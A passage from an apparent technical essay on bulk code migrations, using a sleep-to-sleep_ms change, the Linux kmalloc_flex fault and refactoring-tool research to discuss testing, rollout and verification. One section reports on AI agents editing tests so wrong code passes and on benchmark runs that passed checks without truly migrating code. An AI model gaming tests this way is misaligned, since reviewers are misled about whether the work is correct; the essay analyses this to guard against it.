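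Low coverage is still a useful warning, because a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) reports that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that AI agents changed in Java projects, but 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Agents often write new code, which older tests are unlikely to reach, so tests may cover a larger share of edits to long-standing `sleep` calls. But even at twice the Python rate, about 9,200 of the 20,000 edited calls would never run in a test.

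The author of the `sleep` change can measure the gap by breaking the codemod on purpose. In a scratch copy of the repository, the author removes the multiplication by 1,000, applies the codemod, and runs every shard's tests. If a shard's tests still pass, they don't catch the most likely mistake, and a person should read that shard or write a better test. This takes one extra round of machine time.

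### Static types and staged release

A compiler that checks types examines every line, including those that no test runs. According to Wright, this lets tools reject many bad edits before testing starts. But type checking catches a mistake only if the types distinguish it from correct code. `5` and `5000` are both integers, so a type checker would accept either in a call to `sleep_ms`. If the function took a dedicated duration type, as Google's C++ time library does, the compiler would reject a bare number and require something like `seconds(5)`.

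The last automatic check comes when the new code goes into use. Google recently adapted its server software to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it had mostly used, and Rosie generated 31,984 of the 38,156 commits. Programs that passed their tests on Arm also had to run reliably there before moving over completely. A system called CHAMP starts a few copies on Arm machines, compares their crashes and error rates with those of the x86 copies, and gradually adds more. If the Arm copies do worse, CHAMP withdraws the program from Arm, reports a bug to its owners, and tries again after 30 days.

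In one group of these changes, Google had to roll back 1.8% of applications in early testing and fewer than 0.8% in the final phase. The early rate is high if each failure would otherwise have reached every user. Changing the processor affects speed and memory as well as correctness, so a mechanical source edit should cause fewer problems.

Staged release catches only faults that change something the company measures. If `client.py` retried after 5 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds, the extra requests might show up as higher load. But if a bad edit shortened the delay on the login page in section 4, nothing would crash, and the page would seem slightly faster. Staged release also comes late. Many Google services send a new version to production once per working day by default, so a faulty release may contain dozens of unrelated changes, and an engineer has to find the one that caused the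 fault.

### When a model can edit the tests

Some tests have to change along with the code. Before the migration, the second test above would have replaced `client.sleep` and expected `[5]`. After the codemod runs, `client.py` no longer has a function called `sleep`, so the test fails even though the edit is correct. A second codemod rule can update both the name and the number in the test, and a reviewer can read that rule.

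The danger is greater when a language model edits both the code and the test and is told to keep going until the tests pass. Suppose it omits the multiplication and writes `sleep_ms(5)`. If it then changes only the function's name in the test, the expected value is still `[5]` and the test passes. If it had converted the call correctly, the test would have failed until it also changed the expected value. So in this case, the wrong conversion needs fewer edits to pass the tests than the right one.

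Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeMeepo* that a process which writes its own tests can pass them by weakening the tests as easily as by improving the code. A model that misunderstands the original program may also repeat the misunderstanding in both the code and the tests. Their system, which translates whole projects into another programming language, therefore relies on a test suite that exists before the work starts and that the agents are told not to change. The agent that writes the code receives the pass and fail counts and a diagnosis of each problem, but not the tests' source code. It also writes its own tests to help find bugs, but these don't count towards acceptance.

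A company can't simply forbid all edits to tests, though. In Google's Arm migration, 276 commits changed test code or expected results, because x86 and Arm processors can give slightly different answers that are both valid. Google built an AI agent that edits code until a failing build or test succeeds. Christopher and colleagues undid 245 past commits and asked the agent to fix what broke, and it succeeded on 30%. They caution that some of those fixes may contain errors that no test detected.

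It isn't clear how often agents weaken tests in practice. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely to change tests and to add mocks, a general term for stand-ins like the stubs above. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that giving agents more time to repair such stand-ins made more of them run, but didn't make them behave more like what they replace. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, pull requests involving agents added tests more often than those by people alone, but modified or deleted existing tests less often. When they did modify a test, they were more likely to add checks to it. These results give no reason to think that agents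 routinely weaken tests, but they may not apply to a bulk migration that requires thousands of test edits.

For the `sleep` change, the best protection is a test that nobody has to edit. If the library itself pauses by calling Python's built-in `time.sleep`, a test can record what reaches that function:

```python
def test_waits_five_seconds(monkeypatch):
    waits = []
    monkeypatch.setattr(time, "sleep", waits.append)
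    client.fetch(FailingServer(times=1))
    assert sum(waits) == 5
```

This test gives the correct result before and after the migration because it measures the delay at a point the migration doesn't change. The author can commit tests like this first, then have CI reject any shard in which the model changes them. Other test edits can go in separate commits for a person to read.

### SWE Refactor Bench

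*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that measures how far a fixed set of tests can be trusted when an AI agent does the whole migration. It asked agents to move each of 20 open-source projects to a different technology, for example from C to Rust or from one build system to another, without changing what the software does. Agents had between 6 and 30 hours per project. The benchmark covered eight models in 26 configurations, for a total of 520 runs.

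An agent that changes nothing passes every test of the old behaviour, so the evaluation begins with an audit in which a language model reads the old and new code and decides whether the migration really happened. The run must then pass all the fixed checks for its project, which the researchers recorded by running the original software. There are 130,118 of these checks across the 20 projects. Finally, six other agents each have an hour to find a difference that the fixed checks missed. To reject a run, an agent must produce a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version, and the failure must recur three times.

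| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Total | 520 |
| Passed the audit | 340 |
| Also passed every fixed check | 88 |
| Also survived all six agents | 28 |

Only 5.4% of the runs passed all three stages. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of their fixed checks, but only 26% passed them all. The last few failures were often serious. When agents moved one website from the Vue framework to React, four models each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one because they had changed the home page's address. That change would have broken every bookmark and shared link.

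Another 30 runs passed every fixed check without really migrating the code. In some of them, the agent had left the old code in place behind a thin layer of new code. Large-scale changes can fail similarly. A shard that leaves a `sleep` call unchanged still passes its tests while the old function exists, and only the search for remaining callers, described in section 2, would find that call.

Of the 88 runs with perfect scores on the fixed checks, 60 still had a fault that another agent could demonstrate, usually within about 17 minutes. In one run, the original software accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time, but the new version did not. The researchers hadn't known to test for this. Some of the other 28 runs may have faults that a better agent would find, since 46 runs would have passed without the two strongest of the six agents.

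Rewriting a whole project is much harder than converting one function call, so the 5.4% is weak evidence of how often a model would get a `sleep` edit wrong. But the final stage would suit bulk edits, because the old program is always available for comparison. For the `sleep` change, CI could run the old and new versions of each file on the same inputs, record every delay they request, and report any file where the delays differ.

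## What happens when the rewriting tool itself has a bug?

A bug in a rewriting tool recurs in every call that triggers it. For example, the text command from section 1 turns `sleep(a + b)` into `sleep_ms(a + b * 1000)` because it doesn't put parentheses around the argument. If the author of the `sleep` change had used that command, and 2% of the 20,000 calls had this form, the missing parentheses would have caused 400 identical bugs.

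One of the 400 might be in a program that calls `sleep(backoff + jitter)` before retrying a busy server. With a 30-second backoff and a random jitter of half a second, the program should wait 30.5 seconds, but after the edit it waits 530 milliseconds.

### One mistake in 400 places

The faults reach code that nobody is watching, such as a report that runs once a quarter or a script whose author has left the company. They also take effect at about the same time. If 100 programs share the busy server, they all start retrying nearly 60 times as often when it can least handle the traffic. Four hundred unrelated typos would probably do less damage at any one moment, because they would break different things in different ways.

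When one bug in the tool causes many faults, someone has to notice only one of them. Suppose people have a 1% chance of noticing any particular fault in a given week. With 400 copies of the same fault, the chance that someone notices at least one in the first week is 98%, and that report can lead the author to all the others. With 400 unrelated mistakes, people would find about four in the first week, and about 237 would remain after a year. The advantage shrinks when the faulty pattern is rare. If the tool mishandles only four calls, the chance of a report in the first week is about 4%.

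The bug report also has to reach the change's author. An owner who finds the short delay may just add the parentheses, leaving 399 bad calls elsewhere. A commit message that names the large-scale change and its author makes this less likely, because the owner can see that the same tool edited thousands of other lines.

The author can then search for the other copies:

```
git grep -nE 'sleep_ms\([^()]* [-+] [^()]* \* 1000\)'
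```

This search finds sums and differences, but it misses `sleep_ms(timeout or 5 * 1000)`, which is wrong for the same reason. That call correctly waits five seconds when no timeout is set, but with a timeout of 10 it waits 10 milliseconds. The search also finds `sleep_ms(250 + delay * 1000)`, which a colleague may have written correctly after the migration to mean a quarter of a second plus `delay` seconds. In that case, an automatic repair would break it.

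Starting from the cause is safer. The old code is still in version control, so the author can run the LibCST codemod from section 1 on it and compare the output with the text command's. The outputs match on `sleep(5)` and `sleep(delay)` and differ on every call with missing parentheses. A few differences, such as `(config.delay) * 1000`, are harmless.

### Bugs in refactoring tools

Most research on faulty rewriting tools concerns refactoring engines, the parts of programming editors such as Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA that restructure code without changing what it does. When a programmer asks to rename a method, for example, the engine checks that the change is safe and updates every reference. In *Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines*, Daniel, Dig and colleagues (2007) warned that a faulty engine could wrongly change large bodies of code. They tested the engines in Eclipse and NetBeans,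 another Java editor, with *ASTGen*, a University of Illinois tool that generates syntax trees to use as test programs.

Researchers at the University of Illinois later applied Eclipse's refactorings at many places in well-known open-source projects. They found 77 new bugs in the Java engine and 43 in the C engine, though only 1.4% of the Java refactorings and 7.5% of the C ones failed. They counted a refactoring as failed if the engine reported a problem or the resulting code did not compile, so these rates leave out edits that compiled but changed the program's behavior. They sorted the failures into a small number of groups before looking for the bugs, which works only because one bug tends to produce many similar failures.

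*Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* describes a search for bugs that make refactoring tools change a program's behaviour. The researchers generated every small Java program within set limits, applied 29 refactorings from three tools, and used another program to check for changes in behaviour. They identified 57 bugs that caused compilation errors and 63 that changed behaviour in 153,444 transformations.

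Bug reports from users show a different split between compilation errors and behaviour changes. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) examines 226 reported bugs in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, of which 185 caused compilation errors and 41 changed behaviour. For each of the 41, the researchers had a test that passed on the original program and failed on the refactored one. The two studies cover different refactorings, but the most likely reason for the difference is that people notice and report code that won't compile, while a silent change in behaviour can go unreported for years.

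These tools are still producing new bugs. In *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025), Wang and colleagues studied 518 bugs in the same three Java engines by hand, then used what they learned to find 130 previously unknown bugs in the latest versions.

For a large-scale change in Java or C++, compilation errors are mostly a nuisance, since a shard that doesn't compile won't pass CI. In Python, calling a missing function or passing the wrong type of argument may cause a failure only when the line runs. A new codemod also has far fewer users than Eclipse to report its bugs, although it only has to get one kind of edit right.

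### The kernel conversion of February 2026

The Linux kernel's conversion of almost 20,000 memory allocations (section 4) spread a serious fault, but the rewriting tool did not cause it. The conversion script, *kmalloc objs.cocci*, is labeled "Confidence: High", and it made the edits that Cook intended. The fault was in one of the new functions that those edits called.

That function, `kmalloc_flex`, allocates memory for a structure that ends in a list of variable length. Such a structure often has a field that holds the number of items, and the function checked whether the number would fit in it. In simplified form, the check looked like this:

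```c
/* meant to be true when count is too big for its field */
#define overflows(count)  (!too_big(count))

if (overflows(count))
        return NULL;      /* refuse to allocate */
return allocate(count);
```

The `!` means "not", so the function rejected every number that did fit. Cook explained that an earlier version had returned true when the number fit, and that he had given it a confusing new name and then used it the wrong way round.

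The bug also affected code beyond the allocations. One of the converted calls was in the code that sets up networking when the kernel starts. Torvalds worked out from the compiled program that the compiler had determined this allocation would always fail, so it left out the rest of the setup as code that would never run. It then removed most of another networking function that depended on the setup, and the resulting kernel could not start.

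On the afternoon of 21 February 2026, Torvalds looked at the diff and said the new code was more readable. At 5:33 pm he suspected he would have to revert the whole conversion, because he thought the new functions were too complicated for the compiler. Ten minutes later Cook proposed removing the check. At about six, Torvalds found the stray `!` and concluded that the compiler was not at fault. He committed the repair at 6:12 pm, less than three and a half hours after his comment about readability.

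The repair changed one header file, which fixed every call to `kmalloc_flex`. The calls were spread over at least 310 files, judging by Torvalds's later cleanup commit, *Convert 'alloc_flex' family to use the new default GFP_KERNEL argument*. Reading the calls would not have exposed the fault, because each one was written correctly.

Luck also helped expose the bug. According to Torvalds's commit message in the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/include/linux/slab.h, branch v7.0.12* (2026), the compiled code happened to be such a mess that a separate checking tool printed warnings about it. Without those warnings, the first sign would have been a machine that did not start, and someone would have had to search about 20,000 edits for the cause. The developer Eric Biggers spent a while that evening searching the kernel's history for why his own machine wouldn't start before he noticed the fix.

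Several checks had missed the fault. Cook had started machines with the converted kernel earlier, but had only compiled it in the last few weeks. An automated service that had access to the conversion never reported a problem. The new functions had spent the whole development cycle in linux-next, where developers test upcoming changes together, but the edits that called `kmalloc_flex` had not. By Biggers's analysis, the function always failed unless the kernel was built with a pre-release version of the Clang compiler. Starting one ordinary machine with a kernel that contained one converted call could have revealed the problem weeks earlier.

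Few people had a chance to object, either. Cook had not emailed the conversion to the developers' list because it was so large, though he had published copies for the testing service. One maintainer, Geert Uytterhoeven, learned of it only when he found edits in files he looks after.

While preparing the code for the bulk switch to the new functions, which check types more strictly, Cook also found an older allocation that was too small for the data it had to hold, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/scripts/coccinelle/api/kmalloc_objs.cocci* (2026).

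### Faults that do not repeat

Some faults in a bulk change affect only one or two places, so they lack the advantages of a shared cause. The build failure that Guenter Roeck reported after the kernel conversion (section 5) came from two lines in one file for User Mode Linux. Cook replied that he had missed that version of the kernel in his build tests.

An earlier kernel project had a similar problem. In 2017 Cook was moving the kernel's timers to a new interface, mainly by changing what each timer passes to its callback, the function that runs when the time is up. One part of this work changed files across the whole kernel, and according to its commit message in the Linux kernel's history, no change in behaviour was expected. But in *timer*, Cook (2017) also had to correct two mistakes in converted callbacks. Neither had shown up when he compiled the kernel for ordinary PC processors with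 every optional module switched on, but the kernel's automated test service reported both. Cook did not record whether a script or a person had made the mistakes, and finding one would not necessarily have helped find the other.

A rewriting tool can also fail partway through. When Torvalds used Coccinelle to simplify the converted kernel calls further, it crashed on one file, and he thought his own script was probably the cause. He finished most of the work with plain text commands (section 5). A crash that the author notices is easier to handle than a wrong edit.

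### Limiting the damage

The easiest precaution is to commit a few shards first and wait. The `sleep` change has 400 faults in 800 shards, so ten shards would contain about five, though someone still has to notice one. The author should choose shards from several teams, because programmers on one team tend to write similar code and may never pass a sum to `sleep`. The programs should also run often and have owners who reply quickly.

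An author can also start with the simplest calls, as Hariharan did with constants in the kernel's time-unit conversion (section 1). For the `sleep` change, `sleep(5)` and `sleep(delay)` could go first. Calls with sums or other longer expressions could follow in shards that a person reads. Torvalds had similarly asked Cook to convert only the simple allocations and leave out the ones with variable-length lists.

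Spacing out the remaining commits limits how far a fault spreads before anyone reports it. If Rosie commits 50 `sleep` shards a day and the first complaint arrives after five working days, it will have committed 250 shards containing about 125 faults, and the author can stop the other 550. However, the migration then takes 16 working days, during which colleagues continue to edit the same files.

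Spacing out the changes is harder in the kernel, where Torvalds merged the whole conversion at once, just before the first test release of the new version. Cook said a trial period in linux-next wasn't feasible for such large changes because they conflict with so much other work there. He wondered whether he had missed a less painful method.

Companies that run many online services can also control how quickly a merged change reaches users. Uber's *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* describes a system for this. Uber builds its services from a few large repositories and releases most of the services automatically. Of 500,000 commits analyzed in its Go repository, 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. A bad change to a shared library could therefore reach a large part of the company almost at once. Each service monitored its own release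 for problems, but a service that failed to detect the problem would keep the bad version even while others rolled back.

Uber now ranks its services from tier 5, the least critical, to tier 0, the most critical. When a large change lands, the release system starts with tier 5 and moves up a tier only after a set percentage of the services below have released successfully. A release fails if the service won't start or if it triggers an automatic alert, for example by using too much memory. After too many failures, the system flags the commit, notifies its author, and blocks the commit everywhere until a fix is available.

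The waiting made Uber's first version too slow. Services release mainly during their owners' working hours, and in a simulation, tier 1 services waited at least 40 hours. A change that landed after Monday afternoon in California would not finish that week. Uber used the simulator to find settings that would release every tier within 24 hours for changes landing from Monday to Wednesday, and reports that real releases then matched the predictions. It has not published figures on how many incidents the system prevented.

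Releasing changes to less critical services first has a weakness. The most critical services often have the best monitoring, so the first services to receive a bad change may be the least able to detect it. Uber is considering giving more weight to services with a good record of catching problems.

Uber's system also follows one commit at a time. It would work well for a fault in `sleep_ms` itself, which, much like one in the kernel's `kmalloc_flex`, would affect every program that uses the library. But each of the 800 `sleep` shards might affect only one or two services, so none would count as a large change. The author would have to order the commits by hand, starting with internal tools and ending with the login page.

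### Undoing the change

Wright begins his chapter by asking engineers, among other things, whether they could roll back their largest commit. Just after the commit, they usually can. But if colleagues change 1% of the converted `sleep` calls each week, after four weeks about 800 of the 20,000 lines will no longer match the tool's output, and someone will have to resolve each conflict to roll back the change. A full rollback would also undo 19,600 correct edits to remove 400 bad ones, and every shard would need testing and approval again.

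A codemod that converts `sleep_ms` back to `sleep` would avoid most of the conflicts, but it would turn `sleep_ms(a + b * 1000)` into `sleep((a + b * 1000) / 1000)`, which still waits for the wrong length of time. The author has to recover the original argument from the old code, and then it is easier to correct the 400 calls directly.

The forwarder described in section 2 makes it possible to undo part of the change. While the old `sleep` function exists, a program's owner who needs a quick fix can restore the original line, and that program will work again regardless of what the other 799 shards contain. The library's owners should therefore wait before deleting the function, even after a search finds no remaining callers, so that faults in rarely run programs have time to appear.

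In the kernel, the chance to revert cleanly lasted only a few hours. Torvalds wrote that he "really was just going to revert it all", but he kept the conversion and by midnight had edited many of the same lines again. Other developers then began writing new code with the new functions. In July 2026, *Backport object allocation APIs and two fscrypt fixes* (Biggers, 2026) proposed adding the functions to version 6.12, an older kernel that had never had the conversion. Two fixes to the kernel's file encryption and many other recent changes used the functions, so adding them would make later fixes easier to copy across. The proposed version left out automatic handling of the item count, the feature that had contained the faulty check.

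## What must be true of a generator for reviewing it to replace reviewing its output?

A reviewer who approves the `sleep` codemod and leaves most of its 20,000 edits unread is relying on four premises:

- The transformation is short enough for a person to understand.
- Its text, together with the code at each site, settles what the edit there will be.
- Its failures fall into a few recognisable kinds.
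- A program can detect any edit that departs from it.

If nobody can understand the rule, approving it is a formality. If the rule doesn't determine the exact edit, the reviewer learns what its author wanted but not what changed in each file. If every failure is different, one bug report doesn't help anyone find the others, and nobody can write down what to look for. If nobody detects edits that depart from the rule, someone can slip an unrelated edit into a shard.

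### How far a codemod meets the premises

A deterministic codemod comes close on all four, with some gaps.

The `sleep` codemod is about twenty lines long, but a migration may need many rules that act on one another's output. In Google's time-type migration, as Wright describes it, one tool rewrote a comparison so that a plain number became a duration. This let a second tool change the type of the variable that supplied the number, and that change could create a subtraction for a third tool to simplify. Someone who understood every rule would still struggle to predict the final code. Google made review easier by generating a separate set of edits for each rule.

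A reviewer can also misjudge a short rule. Wasserman reports that Refaster can cause problems when it rearranges expressions that have side effects. Suppose a Java rule replaces `copy(source, target)` with `write(target, source)`, and one program calls `copy(queue.remove(), queue.remove())`. Java evaluates arguments from left to right, so the old code removes the source from the queue first. The new code, `write(queue.remove(), queue.remove())`, removes the target first and so swaps the two, though the edit looks like a harmless rename. Wasserman's team found every such case it knew of through unit tests. Wasserman counts a rule as a refactoring if its author intends it to keep Google's code correct, even if it could break other code, so a reviewer of such a rule also has to know something about the code it will be applied to.

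Codemod failures are usually easy to recognise. According to Wright, errors in large-scale changes generally fall into a small set of categories, so the team running a migration can keep a playbook for them, though there are exceptions, such as the two lines that broke User Mode Linux. It is even easier to detect when a change differs from the script's output, because CI can re-run the script (section 5).

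The time-type tools also avoided errors by leaving some arithmetic unchanged, as they did with ambiguous variable names (section 2). For example, they did not rewrite a multiplication such as `absl::ToInt64Seconds(d) * frames_per_second`, because the result is a number of frames, not a length of time.

### Four properties in one word

Engineers often shorten this argument to the claim that a codemod is safe to approve because it is deterministic. That word can refer to four different properties:

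- **Repeatable:** a rerun on the same code gives the same output.
- **Predictable:** a person who reads the rule can work out what it will produce.
- **Uniform:** similar sites get similar edits.
- **Checkable:** a program can confirm that a result is right without knowing how anyone produced it.

A few imaginary generators show how the properties come apart.

Suppose a company freezes a language model, its software and its hardware so that the same file always produces the same edit. CI can then rerun the model on all 800 shards and confirm that nobody altered its edits. But reviewers can't tell from the prompt or the model's billions of weights whether it converted `sleep(min(delay, 30))` correctly. If it got that call wrong, every rerun will repeat the error. It may also treat similar calls differently, because variable names, comments and surrounding code all affect its output, whereas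 the codemod's output depends only on the call.

A reviewer can approve a code formatter's output without knowing anything about the formatter if a separate program parses the old and new files after each run and rejects the result when their syntax trees differ. This holds even if the formatter chooses its line breaks at random and nobody can predict the layout. Black, a popular Python formatter, makes a similar comparison on its own output by default. The guarantee covers only what the program compares. Ordinary syntax trees leave out comments, so a formatter that deleted every comment would pass.

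Finally, suppose the author sends an instruction sheet to 50 contractors, who each convert 400 calls by hand. Even if the sheet is clearer than any codemod, two contractors could handle the same unusual call differently, and one of them may be careless. A sensible reviewer would therefore not approve all 20,000 edits after reading only the sheet.

| Generator | Repeatable | Predictable | Uniform | Checkable |
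|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sleep` codemod | yes | mostly | yes | a re-run confirms only where the edits came from |
| Frozen model | yes | no | no | a re-run confirms only where the edits came from |
| Random formatter | no | no | no | yes |
| Contractors | no | partly | no | not without a separate check |

A prompt is much like the contractors' sheet. When Google used its Gemini model to move Java code from the Joda-Time library to Java's own time library, Nikolov and colleagues included instructions such as calling `java.time.Duration.ofMillis()` instead of `joda.time.Duration.millis()`. Those instructions are as precise as a codemod's rules. But the migration also changed the types that classes exposed to one another, and the model had no record from one request to the next of whether a file it referred to had already been migrated. It had to produce either a direct call or a type conversion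 without the information needed to choose between them. The instructions didn't settle which was right, and contractors working in parallel would have had the same difficulty.

Reviewers can avoid reading the edits in two ways. If the generator is predictable, they can read it instead, and use uniformity and repeatability to find exceptions and tampering. Alternatively, a program can check every result, and then the generator can be a codemod, a model or a group of contractors.

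### When the better edit is harder to approve

Many programs store a timeout in milliseconds and divide by 1,000 to call `sleep`. A codemod and a model might convert such a call differently:

```python
sleep(timeout_ms / 1000)                # before
sleep_ms((timeout_ms / 1000) * 1000)    # the codemod's edit
sleep_ms(timeout_ms)                    # a model's edit
```

The codemod's line is clumsy, but anyone who has read the rule would expect it. Most programmers would prefer the model's line. To approve it, though, a reviewer has to look at the old code and see that the division and the multiplication cancel. A pattern tool that looked only at the new line would make mistakes, because the same line can replace different code:

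| Before | After | Same delay? |
|---|---|---|
| `sleep(timeout_ms / 1000)` | `sleep_ms(timeout_ms)` | yes, apart from rounding |
| `sleep(timeout_ms // 1000)` | `sleep_ms(timeout_ms)` | no: 1,500 ms used to become one second |
| `sleep(timeout_ms)` | `sleep_ms(timeout_ms)` | no: the new delay is a thousandth of the old one |

In the last row, the original programmer probably passed milliseconds by mistake, so the model may have fixed a bug. Google designed its time-type tools to preserve such bugs. They turned a call that passed milliseconds as seconds into `func(absl::Seconds(wait_milliseconds))`, which still waits too long but makes the mistake obvious. Wright explains that even fixes that look minor can have unexpected effects in a large system, so engineers should make them separately. The `sleep` codemod would likewise produce `sleep_ms(timeout_ms * 1000)`, which a reader might well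 question.

An engineer can get the tidier code from a codemod by adding a clean-up rule. Google did this for expressions like `absl::Seconds(number_of_milliseconds / 1000.0)`. For `sleep_ms`, a comby rule might be:

```
comby 'sleep_ms((:[e] / 1000) * 1000)' 'sleep_ms(:[e])' .py -in-place
```

Many reviewers would approve this Comby rule, but it has a bug. Comby ignores operator precedence, so in `sleep_ms((grace + timeout_ms / 1000) * 1000)` it matches `:[e]` to `grace + timeout_ms`. The rewritten call is `sleep_ms(grace + timeout_ms)`, which turns a grace period of two seconds into two milliseconds. A rule that works on the syntax tree would avoid this bug, but somebody would still have to write another rule for `sleep(timeout_ms * 0.001)` and for each further variation, whereas a model may handle them all without explicit instructions.

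### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Compiler engineers have faced the same choice between reviewing a generator and checking its output. A compiler turns source code into machine code that almost nobody reads, and a compiler bug can silently produce a wrong program.

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves like the source program. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes how it translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. The proof covers every program that CompCert can compile, so nobody needs to check the output of individual runs. At that time the proof did not cover the parser or the assembler.

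Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, proposed checking each run of a compiler rather than proving the compiler correct. Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that continually react to their surroundings, into C. After each run, an analyser compares the source with the generated code and produces either a proof that the C code correctly implements the source or a counterexample in which the two behave differently. A separate program, simple enough to verify almost by inspection, then checks the proof. One reason for this approach is that any change to a proved compiler requires redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the compiler's design.

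Leroy states the difference precisely. If `S` is the source program, `C` is the compiled code and `S ≈ C` means that `C` preserves the behaviour of `S`, then:

```
verified compiler:    if Comp(S) = OK(C),         then S ≈ C
verified validator:   if Validate(S, C) = true,   then S ≈ C
```

Each line has to hold for every `S` and `C`. The compiler, `Comp`, doesn't appear in the second line, so a company could replace it with a buggy compiler, a language model or a random text generator, and any output that passed the validator would still be correct. Leroy points out that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives guarantees as strong as a verified compiler's. This is attractive when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler.

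Both approaches permit failure. A compiler that always reported an error would count as correct under the first approach, though it would be useless. A validator has to reject some correct translations, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. In a large-scale change, a person would then have to review some correct edits.

Refactoring proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, already works this way. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) used a language model to rewrite Lean proofs to make them shorter and quicker to check. The system kept a rewrite only if it was an improvement and Lean's checker accepted it in every required version. The final proofs for 60 problems passed all 127 checks. The theorems stayed the same, so nobody had to know how the model found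 the new proofs.

### Checking that two pieces of code are equivalent

Ordinary code has no such ready-made check. According to Pnueli and colleagues, validation needs a common mathematical description of both programs, a definition of a correct translation, and an automated way to prove that a translation meets that definition. Even the definition is awkward for the `sleep` change, because the old and new programs call different functions.

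*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) shows the difficulty. A model generated arguments that pairs of code snippets were or were not equivalent, and a formal tool checked them. The tool treated functions as black boxes and assumed that two with different names were different. This helped it catch all six of the model's false claims of equivalence in a set of 20 examples, but it would also make the tool reject every correct `sleep` edit.

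The forwarder from section 2 connects the two functions by defining `sleep(seconds)` as `sleep_ms(seconds * 1000)`. Substituting this definition into `sleep(timeout_ms / 1000)` gives `sleep_ms((timeout_ms / 1000) * 1000)`, which is exactly the codemod's edit. A checker could confirm this without doing any arithmetic, as long as `sleep` in that file is the library's function. The model's edit is equivalent only if multiplying by 1000 undoes the division, and floating-point rounding can prevent that. With a timeout of 1,001 milliseconds, Python calculates `(1001 / 1000) * 1000` as 1000.9999999999999. A checker that required exact equality would therefore accept the codemod's clumsy edit and reject the model's better one.

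Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, suggest possible solutions to both problems. To handle effects on the outside world, they suggest modelling a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it makes. Two versions of a program that uses `sleep` would be equivalent if they always requested the same delays. To handle rounding, they suggest replacing equality with a looser relation, such as a limit on the relative error. They warn that a relation that is too loose can let a rewrite drop behaviour that callers need. For example, a tolerance of one millisecond would allow `sleep_ms(0)` to replace `sleep(0.001)`, and a loop that checked a device a thousand times a second would run without pausing. A tolerance of one part in a billion would reject that edit but still accept `sleep_ms(timeout_ms)`.

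In one study, AI agents worked only on functions that perform no I/O. For each function, they had to write a faster version and prove in Lean that it gave the same result for every input. The old function served as the specification, so nobody had to write a separate one. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 small functions. They also produced 92 proved rewrites in 17 real applications, but only after other agents had translated those applications from C, C++, Go or Rust into Lean. The proofs compare one Lean version with another and don't cover the translation. Across the 40 programs translated in the study, the Lean versions passed about 88% of the tests that the originals passed. A company with 8,000 Python files couldn't yet use this method to check its edits.

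The closest work to checking a code edit in place deals with LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers use between source code and machine code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool in which a model tries to prove that a rewrite is valid while also looking for a counterexample. Lean checks whichever the model finds. Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases, and the undecided one was an invalid rewrite.

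Trivet took an average of 684 seconds to prove a valid rewrite without loops. At that speed, proving 20,000 `sleep` edits separately would take about 3,800 hours of computing, but one proof for each common form of call would cover most of them. Alive2, an established checker that doesn't use a language model, proved the easier cases in less than a second each but failed to finish 10 of 30 valid rewrites within two hours. Trivet currently handles integer instructions and a restricted class of loops, but not the decimal numbers that most delays in seconds require.

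Proofs also need maintenance, because a proof about a program can break even when a refactoring leaves the program's behaviour unchanged (*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, 2026). A bulk edit to code that already has proofs could leave the code's owners with many proofs to repair.

Where a proof is impractical, a program can run the old and new code on many generated inputs and compare the results, as section 6 suggested for delays. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) did this for 3,538 Python refactorings by six models, using 1,000 or 2,000 inputs for each. It found 933 that changed the output, and 202 of those had passed the existing tests. The models were GPT-4o and smaller open ones, so current models probably make fewer mistakes, but the existing tests would be just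 as weak at catching the ones that remain. Generated inputs can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, 2,000 random inputs have about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

### Trusting a generator nobody can read

A defender of models can reply that programmers already trust generators they have never read. Few people who use the Clang compiler have studied its source code, and very few check the machine code it produces. They trust it because it has worked well for many people over many years. By the same reasoning, they could trust a model that has converted a million calls with hardly any errors. A readable rule can still be wrong, as the comby command above shows, so a model with an excellent record could easily be safer than a new codemod that two people have read.

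This is a good argument about average error rates. A long record is direct evidence of how often a generator fails, while reading a rule gives only indirect evidence. Meta uses such records to decide which model-written diffs need human review (section 10). But a record helps predict errors only in similar edits by the same generator. If the provider replaces the model or the author rewrites the prompt, much of the evidence no longer applies.

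Easy cases can also dominate a model's record. Suppose a model has converted 20,000 calls, of which 200 were unusual, and it makes mistakes only on unusual calls, getting one in 100 wrong. It will have made about two mistakes, for a record of 99.99% correct. If the next migration consists mainly of unusual calls, the error rate will be about 100 times higher. With the codemod, a reviewer can read the code and look for calls it would get wrong.

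A model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 edits will make about 20 in the `sleep` change, and its average error rate won't help anyone find them. By contrast, when a codemod has a bracket bug, its author can search for the calls that trigger it.

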